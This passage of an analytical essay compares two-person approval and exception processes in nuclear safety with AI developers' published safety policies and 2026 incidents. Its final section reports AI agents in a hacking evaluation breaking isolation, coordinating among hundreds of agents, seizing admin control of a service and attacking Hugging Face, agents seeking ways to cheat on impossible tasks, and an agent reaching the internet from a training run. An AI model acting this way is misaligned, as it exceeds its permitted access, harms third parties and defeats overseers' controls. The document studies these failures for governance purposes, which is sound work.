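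The dependence equations can be used to calculate how much less careful reviewers would have to become to cancel the benefit of adding a second one. If a careful reviewer working alone misses one flaw in ten, two highly dependent reviewers are no better once relying on each other raises their individual miss rates to about 17 per cent. For two fully independent reviewers, the rate would have to rise to about 32 per cent, so a smaller drop in care cancels the benefit for pairs who already tend to make the same mistakes.

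The nursing trials offer some support for Sagan. Early-career nurses checked less effectively when they knew a colleague would check after them. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses raised a concern and the second nurse wrongly reassured them. A nurse working alone might have acted on that concern, so in those cases the second nurse may have removed a protection.

The usual reply is that the effect depends on how an organisation designs the roles. Approvers can most easily leave the work to each other when they have the same vague job. If one must explain in writing why the change keeps the procedure's intent, and the other must explain what could go wrong in the plant's current condition, a missing answer is easy to notice and to trace to one person.

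However, if the approvers divide the work into entirely separate questions, only one person looks for each flaw. Both should therefore still answer the main question, whether the exception should go ahead, before they compare views. Either should also be able to refuse without persuading the other, so that a doubt isn't dropped just because a colleague offers reassurance.

This reply is convincing but limited. The medication studies don't compare different ways of designing the roles, though they do show that slackening is not inevitable, since the experienced nurses gained from working in pairs. Better roles also don't address the extra risks that managers may take. If a company grants twice as many exceptions because each one now has two signatures, it could end up less safe even if every review improves.

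### Whether an AI system can be the second reviewer

An AI system is available at any hour and has no promised restart date to meet. It could also search the whole safety report and years of correspondence, which two people on a night shift are unlikely to do. How much it adds as a second reviewer still depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first reviewer.

A second language model may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture did so substantially more often. More accurate models also did so more often, so choosing the two best models could produce a pair that makes fewer mistakes but has a larger proportion of them in common.

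This measure differs from *q* because it counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give the chance that one model errs when the other has. It does suggest that models often go wrong in the same way. If an engineer uses a model to draft a request for an exception, a closely related model may find the draft's faulty reasoning persuasive. The measurements date from June 2025 and do not cover the newest models, though the pattern with accuracy gives little reason to expect the problem has gone away.

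A person and an AI system may make a better pair than two AI systems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same specific criticism of the same part of a paper in 3.4 per cent of cases. The overlap was 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI reviewer, and 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers. Replacing one human on a panel with an AI reviewer therefore kept most of the variety, while a panel made up only of AI reviewers was much more repetitive.

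The scientists judged that 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. Three AI reviewers together commented on most of the same parts of the papers as the human panel, but made only about half of its specific criticisms. An AI reviewer might likewise comment on the faulty step in a changed procedure but miss the fault.

The overlap between two reviewers' criticisms is also an imperfect guide to how often they make the same mistakes. A scientific paper can have dozens of faults worth mentioning, so two good reviewers may choose different ones. An unsafe exception may have only one fault that matters, and two reviewers whose criticisms rarely overlap could still both miss it.

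The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed the people involved. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20.2 per cent did not. Yet 49.4 per cent thought the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The survey collected opinions and did not count missed errors, but the results are consistent with the argument for using AI reviews in addition to human ones.

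For exceptions, the safest way to use an AI system at present is probably as an extra reader whose comments go to two human approvers. The approvers should record their own concerns before they see what the system found, because a message that it found no problems would prime their own review of the request.

If the AI system gave one of the two approvals, a requester could reword a refused request and resubmit it until the system agreed, unless someone kept and read the earlier attempts. If the exception would relax a safeguard on an AI model, that model or a closely related one would also be a poor reviewer, since the safeguard exists because the developer does not fully trust the model's behaviour.

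### Review load

Even well-chosen reviewers can't do much if they have too many requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

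The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company filled much of the gap with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
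| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless. But the number of commented reviews stayed flat while the workload doubled, which suggests that reviewers had no more time to give.

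The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but cautioned that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about whether the code will be easy to maintain. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the harm from losing it may not yet have appeared.

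This was one company, unusually enthusiastic about AI, and most code changes are far less serious than an exception to a safety rule. The pressure on reviewers could still be similar. If AI tools help staff design and propose more experiments, staff may also request more exceptions, while the number of qualified reviewers grows slowly. Requiring two approvals doubles the reviewing work for each request. Without more reviewers or fewer requests, the organisation may end up with two approvals given without comment instead of one careful review.

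He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. For exceptions, an organisation could track how many each approver handles, how long they spend and how often they refuse or change a request. A low refusal rate may simply mean that staff submit only sensible requests. But if refusals and questions both fell as the workload rose, managers would have good reason to recheck some approved exceptions.

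## What AI developers' written policies say about exceptions

AI developers set out their main safety commitments in frontier safety policies, which are published rules on when a model's dangerous capabilities require safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

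Suppose a research team wants to switch off a classifier for two days to see what a model does without it. The classifier checks the model's output for help with cyberattacks. A nuclear plant would record a request like this on a form with a reason, two signatures and a date. OpenAI's published frameworks have no equivalent form. Whether the team needs permission depends largely on how OpenAI worded the requirement that the classifier helps to meet.

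### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model that reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework, which dates from April 2025, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

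The framework rarely requires a particular safeguard. An appendix suggests many, including training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and checking customers' identities, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist. The team that switches off the classifier therefore breaks the rule only if the remaining safeguards no longer reduce the risk enough, which is a matter of judgement.

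A nuclear procedure fixes the steps, and the intent test protects the purpose behind them. OpenAI has instead written down the purpose and left most of the steps open. That is sensible for a technology whose safeguards change every few months, and it lets staff replace a weak safeguard with a better one without asking for an exception. But it also lets staff remove a safeguard without anyone having to record a departure, because the removal may not violate the written policy.

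Switching off the classifier for customers of a model already on sale would probably count as a significant change in deployment conditions, which brings the model back under review. How the framework applies to a small internal test is less clear. For cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment", and two days of work by one team might not be large-scale.

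When a review takes place, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, examines a safeguards report covering how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose other safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

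OpenAI's leadership can decide without anyone else's agreement, and even without the advisory group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework does not require the members or the chair to be independent of the people responsible for products.

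This arrangement is defensible because it makes one identifiable person accountable for the decision and prevents a slow committee from holding up an urgent new safeguard. However, it also lets leadership relax a safeguard without waiting for advice. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but this helps less if the group took no part in the decision.

The safety committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are a real check on management, but there is no deadline for using them, and neither the committee nor the board has to approve anything beforehand. Under the nuclear rule, two people must approve a change before it is made, and the wider review must follow within 14 days.

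OpenAI is stricter about its computer systems. Under the security practices it requires for High-capability models, changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review", with full records and a way to undo them. So if the classifier runs on equipment that OpenAI counts as critical infrastructure, the research team may need approval from more than one person to switch it off. If the company instead treats the request as a question about acceptable risk, one person can decide. As at Watts Bar, whoever classifies the request strongly influences how much review it gets.

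The framework's fast track serves a different purpose from the nuclear short route. Staff can ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and the chair should coordinate any immediate response with leadership. A team in a hurry to run an experiment could not easily claim such an emergency.

### Permission to lower safeguards when a competitor does

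One clause does expressly allow OpenAI to reduce its own requirements in an area where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and provide information to show that they are.

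The argument behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a certain cyberattack, refusing to give them in ChatGPT may inconvenience legitimate researchers while hardly slowing an attacker. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is expensive or hard to obtain, or when a second source would make misuse easier.

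This is hard to classify as either an exception or an amendment. The text stays the same, as with an exception, but the lower requirement has no end date and applies to a whole area of capability. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore the earlier requirement if the competitor improves its safeguards or withdraws the model.

An airline's minimum equipment list settles the details in advance, but under this clause OpenAI would choose the new level of safeguards only after a competitor's release, when commercial pressure is likely to be high. The clause's best feature is the public acknowledgement, because outsiders would at least know that the company had used the clause.

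The rule for Critical models looks much firmer, since OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it said that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could resume development without anyone outside the company agreeing that the safeguards it had specified were suitable.

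### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and only some risks from internal use. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides, so the chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision.

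If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Its policy has no provision for deploying the model temporarily despite the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold".

Those conditions could partly substitute for an expiry date. In the example, OpenAI's justification might state that the risk is acceptable only while the cyberattack classifier is running. Anyone who wanted to switch the classifier off for customers could then see that this would remove a basis for the approval. But the permission does not end automatically when a condition is no longer met. As in a nuclear emergency departure, somebody has to notice the change.

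For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will do a new assessment and update its published risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. It also considers every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating. It can skip that update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's criteria, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

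These exceptions to a reporting duty are settled in advance. The last one avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but it depends on a planned release happening on time. If the release is delayed by three months, the old report could stay in place until the next six-monthly check.

### Anthropic's interim measures and missed requirements

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI. Version 2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, also said that if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were.

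This commitment allows a substitute safeguard but still requires protection. If the cyberattack classifier were unfinished, for instance, Anthropic might block the model from answering any questions about hacking. The interim period ends when the required safeguards are complete, not on a fixed date. This prevents a gap in protection, but it also means that a late classifier automatically extends the temporary arrangement.

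Version 2 also kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and let staff report possible violations to that person anonymously. In 2026 Anthropic widened the reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about potential violations, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). An informal inquiry could be especially useful before an experiment, because a researcher could ask whether switching off the classifier would break the policy without accusing a colleague of anything.

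In the version history, Anthropic is also unusually frank about small failures. In October 2024 it reported finishing its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The extra time had let staff improve their methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. Staff had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy with ones they considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, and those in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy.

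Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the late evaluations, since a careful test three days late is probably more useful than a rushed one on time. But in its account, Anthropic doesn't mention anyone approving the departures beforehand. A short written extension would have dealt with the delay and left the deadline in force. Instead, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations by about 90 days, to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work.

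Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Looser rules or an exception process can provide flexibility, but an exception process also lets the company count the exceptions. If evaluations need an extension every time, the company has good evidence that the interval is too short.

Anthropic's security and access plans from the same month came closer to an exception process. Anthropic planned to grant only temporary access to model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and to require a stated justification and an employee's approval. It also planned to relax safeguards for some outside partners, for purposes such as safety testing. To compensate, it would first vet the partners' trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding and did not say who would approve a partner's relaxed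 safeguards or when they would end.

As with OpenAI's rules, much depends on how the company classifies a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to make an additional case about the risk of models pursuing harmful goals once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Doing the additional work when the classification is doubtful is a good solution, because the company then loses little if it classified the model wrongly.

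### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, even when the policy did not require it. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, because a company without any policy has the same freedom.

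This was an amendment. An exception to the old pledge might have allowed one named model to continue training for 30 days while engineers finished a safeguard. The pledge would still have applied to every other model, and to that one again after the 30 days. The amendment removed the old pledge, so Anthropic no longer had to justify each departure from it.

An amendment has an advantage over a private exception because people can see it. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, so critics could object. If the company no longer intended to keep the pledge, changing it openly was also better than leaving it on the website. But publishing a decision does not give outsiders a say in it. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework". The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, needed the NRC's approval before reducing a commitment in its quality-assurance plan.

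The table shows the amendments since the first version. The last column is a judgement based on Anthropic's summaries and, for version 3.0, Semafor's report.

| Version | Took effect | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the evaluation interval from three months to six | Looser on timing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two | Mostly tighter |
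| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard must address | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the general pledge to pause; introduced published safety goals and risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave an oversight trust more power over external reviews | Tighter |
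| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

Some amendments have strengthened Anthropic's policy and others have weakened it. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to remove sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard, and called the change a minor revision. The change matters because two-person control exists partly to stop dishonest insiders.

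The website offers marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for version 3.0, the amendment that changed the most, though a complete rewrite is hard to mark up usefully.

Anthropic amended the new policy three times in its first 91 days. American nuclear plants need a quick route for exceptions partly because amending a licence is slow. A developer that can rewrite its policy in a few weeks has less need for an exception process, and may find it simpler to change the rule for everybody than to explain why one project should be exempt.

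Version 3.2 adds some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, so the company can't pick a friendly reviewer on its own. But approving reviewers is different from approving a departure, and a review of a published report is likely to come after the team has finished its two-day experiment.

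Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a similar policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties, a much weaker commitment than requiring a second person to approve exceptions.

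### OpenAI's new rules for training

After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began to write much more specific rules for training and testing. Under monitoring rules that Help Net Security described in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, unlike the practice operators described at Watts Bar.

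On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Several senior managers should review each case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

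This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which lets the chief executive or the designee decide without anyone else's agreement. It also goes further than the usual nuclear rule in one respect, because it requires an approver whose main job is safety. The head of research is less independent, because the guidelines make that person accountable for the run. OpenAI wants this accountability to count in performance reviews, which should give research managers a personal reason to take the safety case seriously.

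Vetoes will also stop some safe work. If each of three reviewers wrongly vetoed one safe run in ten, independently of the others, they would together block about 27 safe runs in 100. Blocking a training run mostly loses time and money, so the veto rule may be acceptable there. It would be much worse for urgent repairs to a safeguard.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the vetoes but would ideally also give them to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. The reactor startup at Watts Bar supports including technical staff, since the operators had already seen the problem when their managers overrode them. OpenAI's guidelines also provide for recording dissent, through an exercise in which staff imagine in advance how a run might go wrong. This could preserve an engineer's objection but wouldn't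 stop the run.

The guidelines are not yet firm rules. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of its safety publications, describes them as "initial guidelines". IT之家 reported that OpenAI had started applying them and expected to keep adjusting them. They do not cover the use of a finished model by OpenAI or its customers. They would therefore apply to the team with the classifier if it wanted to switch the classifier off during reinforcement learning, but not if it was testing a finished model.

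### Approval enforced by software

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can block a model from running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj 2026) explains how it works. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software running the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated and rejects all further requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software running the model stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

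Every research job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with some independence, must be linked to an approved safety case. If this rule were only written down, it would depend on busy people remembering it, as the correction at Brunswick did. Control Room makes it much harder to start work without approval. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in the Russian publication The Insider, adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

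Software can more easily confirm that an approval exists than judge whether it fits the job. Suppose the team already has an approved safety case that assumes the cyberattack classifier is on. The team could link the new experiment, which runs without the classifier, to the old case, perhaps in good faith because most of the work is the same. Unless a person or another check compares the two, the job might receive a valid approval number although nobody has considered the missing classifier.

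Neither Raj nor The Insider specifies who approves a safety case for Control Room, how many people must agree, or when an approval expires. The September guidelines suggest that senior managers would review the case for a major training run. The chief scientist probably doesn't also read one for every small evaluation.

If Control Room fails, all requests are refused until it is working again. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and was due to cover the rest within days. Refusing by default is the safer choice for ordinary research, and it resembles how the NRC treats a request for enforcement discretion, where no answer amounts to a refusal. It would be a problem if investigators needed a model to understand an incident while the system was down. The published accounts do not describe an emergency override.

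OpenAI described its wider process on 18 November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The word "may" makes it unclear whether the group reviews every decision.

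The same post commits OpenAI to training its most advanced models without live internet access. The rule applies regardless of risk, so a researcher can't satisfy it by arguing that the risk is low enough. A researcher who needs one live connection for an afternoon has to get an exception, persuade the company to change the rule, or break it. As OpenAI adopts more rules like this, it will have a greater need for a written process for exceptions.

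The table puts the same questions to each of OpenAI's rules. The last two rows rely on press reports.

| Rule | May someone waive a requirement or use an interim measure? | Who decides? | Must a second person agree? | Is that person independent of the product side? | Expiry | Who is told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework: accepting remaining risk | Leadership can accept the risk; no separate waiver stated | Chief executive or designee | No | Not applicable | Not stated | Board committee has visibility; public disclosures for major releases |
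| Preparedness Framework: matching a competitor | Yes, on conditions | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The public |
| Preparedness Framework: critical infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the company keeps records |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | As in the Preparedness Framework | No | Not applicable | No date; conditions that could end the justification | Published model reports |
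| Safety-case guidelines | Not reported | Senior managers | Yes; each has a veto | The head of safety has a separate role | Not reported | Public disclosure proposed |
| Control Room | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Two sets of outside rules now affect how a developer changes its policy or departs from it. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both, so its commitments show how one large developer interprets them.

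When OpenAI amends its policy, it promises to record material changes and the reasons for them in a changelog, published within 30 days of the update. The safety committee of its foundation's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary receive material updates "for oversight". The advisory group, several senior officers and executive leadership may propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. The section headed "Update and approval process" doesn't name the person or body that approves an update.

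A change could therefore be in force for four weeks before the public learns of it. This is still more open than the usual practice at nuclear plants, where the form for a temporary change normally stays in the plant's files. But readers of a changelog can only object to a change; they don't decide whether to approve it, as the plant's committee must.

OpenAI promises to assess its framework at least once every 12 months and, if it finds that it has not adhered to the framework under the EU Code, to draw up and carry out a remediation plan. This resembles the corrective action that plant owners describe to the NRC after a violation, and it offers no way to get permission beforehand. If the research team's two-day test broke the framework just after one annual assessment, OpenAI might not discover this until the next scheduled assessment almost a year later, when few people would remember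 why the classifier had been off.

The two commitments also give a company some reason to prefer amendments to exceptions. If it departs from its published framework, it has to explain and correct the departure, whereas if it rewrites the relevant sentence first, it has to publish a changelog entry. The company has a similar reason to prefer wording such as "sufficiently minimize" to a specific requirement, because everyone can see when it misses a specific requirement. A developer that grants a narrow exception, writes down the reason and restores the safeguard two days later has a departure on its record, even though it may have been more careful than one that deletes the requirement.

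## What the incidents of 2026 show about exceptions at AI developers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran tests much like those of the invented research team that wants its cyberattack classifier off for two days. It had AI agents try to solve hacking problems with the classifiers off, to find out how capable the models were. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in those tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during testing. In September, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training run that should have had no internet access.

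The companies have published a good deal about which safeguards were missing but much less about who decided the work could go ahead without them, how many people agreed and when the permission ended.

### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests without the classifiers that protect its products, because it needs to know a model's full abilities before choosing safeguards for release. This is a sound reason, since the results would otherwise partly reflect the effect of the classifiers.

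Other protections were missing. The table is based on the technical report, OpenAI's first announcement (2026) and its longer August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Safeguard | State during the evaluation | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity | Off | Yes |
| The models' own refusals of cyber requests | Reduced | Yes |
| Standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions, as used in products | Not applied | Unclear |
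| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running | Unclear |
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | In place, but it failed | No |

The entries marked "unclear" reflect a change in OpenAI's explanation. In July it wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the test was about cyber vulnerabilities. In August it wrote that it had not extended those safeguards to all internal evaluations, and that its monitoring had concentrated on staff's use of coding agents. The July wording suggests that OpenAI decided to leave the safeguards off for this test, but the August wording suggests that it had never arranged for them to cover such tests. This matters because staff would have no reason to request an exception to a safeguard that was never meant to apply.

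At least some safeguards were therefore off on purpose. OpenAI does not say in either post who authorised this or how many people agreed. It described the testing as routine in its technical report, so staff may have been repeating what they did for each new model, without a separate decision in July.

The posts give no expiry date either. The classifiers appear to have been off for as long as the evaluation ran, which was at least from 26 June until an outage on 4 July, and again from 7 July until staff began stopping the runs on 19 July.

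A practice with no end date is risky when models improve quickly. Testing without a classifier may be reasonable for a model that can't do much damage, but staff can carry the same settings over to a far more capable one without anyone reconsidering whether they are still reasonable. Most of the activity in July came from a research model that OpenAI described as highly capable and never intended to release.

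OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI on METR's behalf, without payment but with free use of OpenAI's models. They studied the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's own investigation process and its plans for repair were out of scope, so the report doesn't cover who approved the test.

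### What reviewers could have asked

Two qualified reviewers would probably have agreed to switch the classifiers off. They could still have asked what would replace the classifiers, as the NRC does when an operator wants to run a plant for an extra day with a broken generator.

The purpose of the test was a good reason to remove the classifiers, but not to go without monitoring. With the classifiers off, the test relied heavily on isolation, so staff needed a way to know if the isolation failed. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't block the model's work, so it need not distort the measurement.

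OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The people who made the estimate knew what had happened, and the monitors available in July, before they were improved, might have done worse. Even so, a day's warning would have been enough to stop the runs.

Reviewers might also have asked the team to drop the tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, or to limit how long an agent could keep trying. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have no solution. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

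This is much easier to see in hindsight. The team wanted to know what the models could do with a great deal of effort, and a task that no model has solved may simply be hard. But both conditions would have taken little work, and a reviewer who didn't have to produce the test results would have had less reason to resist them.

### Two decisions to carry on

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

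The agents' activity caused the service to fail on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Four days later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved restarting the evaluations.

The restart is the best place in the incident for two-person approval. Work had already stopped and nobody's safety depended on resuming it that day, so the decision could have waited for someone to read the file. OpenAI also had fresh evidence that its agents could defeat its controls.

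However, the value of a second approval would have depended on who gave it. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message exchange or appreciate its significance. Two approvers from the incident response would both have lacked that understanding, so the second signature would have added very little. An approver from the team that saw the behaviour in May would have had a specific reason to object.

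Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of them, and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart.

Two-person approval is harder to apply to the advice of 27 June, because the run was already under way and could continue without anyone's approval. Most approval rules apply when work starts. A rule could treat continuing after a serious alert as a new exception, which would have required two people to agree that the run was still safe. This would also interrupt a lot of harmless work, since most such alerts presumably turn out to be minor.

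### Anthropic and the error that nobody approved

According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Anthropic said in July that its Claude models hacked the three companies while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Gioino's summary of the disclosure does not name anyone who approved running them without these protections. It also does not say whether staff had removed the protections for the tests or had never applied them to tests at all.

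Configuration errors also seem to have contributed. According to a headline that ran with ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, "misconfigurations" from Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI systems, led to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

A configuration error can remove the same safeguard from a test as an approved exception. When an exception is approved, the record shows which safeguard somebody decided to do without and why. But after a configuration error, everybody believes that the safeguard is on, so nobody files a request and the approval process never starts.

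Suppose a team plans a hacking test on machines with no internet access. An engineer copies the settings from an earlier test that needed to download software, and one line still allows outside connections. Two reviewers read the plan, ask good questions and approve it. They are right that the plan is safe, but the machines aren't set up the way it describes.

Two-person approval would catch this error only if it covered the configuration. The second reviewer would have to read the settings that the machines will use, or see the result of a trial connection made before any model starts. A developer that required a second approval without this verification could still miss the copied line.

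A check made when an exception begins can also go out of date. OpenAI warned in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create security gaps. Settings that two people correctly approved on Monday may be unsafe by Friday, even if each later change looked harmless to the person who made it. An automatic test that repeatedly tries the connection suits this problem better than a one-time approval.

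Using an outside contractor makes review harder, because the developer's reviewers know which of the model's safeguards are off, while the contractor knows how the test machines are set up. If they don't share this information, each may relax a protection, assuming the other's is in place. It has not been established whether this happened in Anthropic's tests, but the possibility is a reason to have at least one reviewer examine the whole arrangement.

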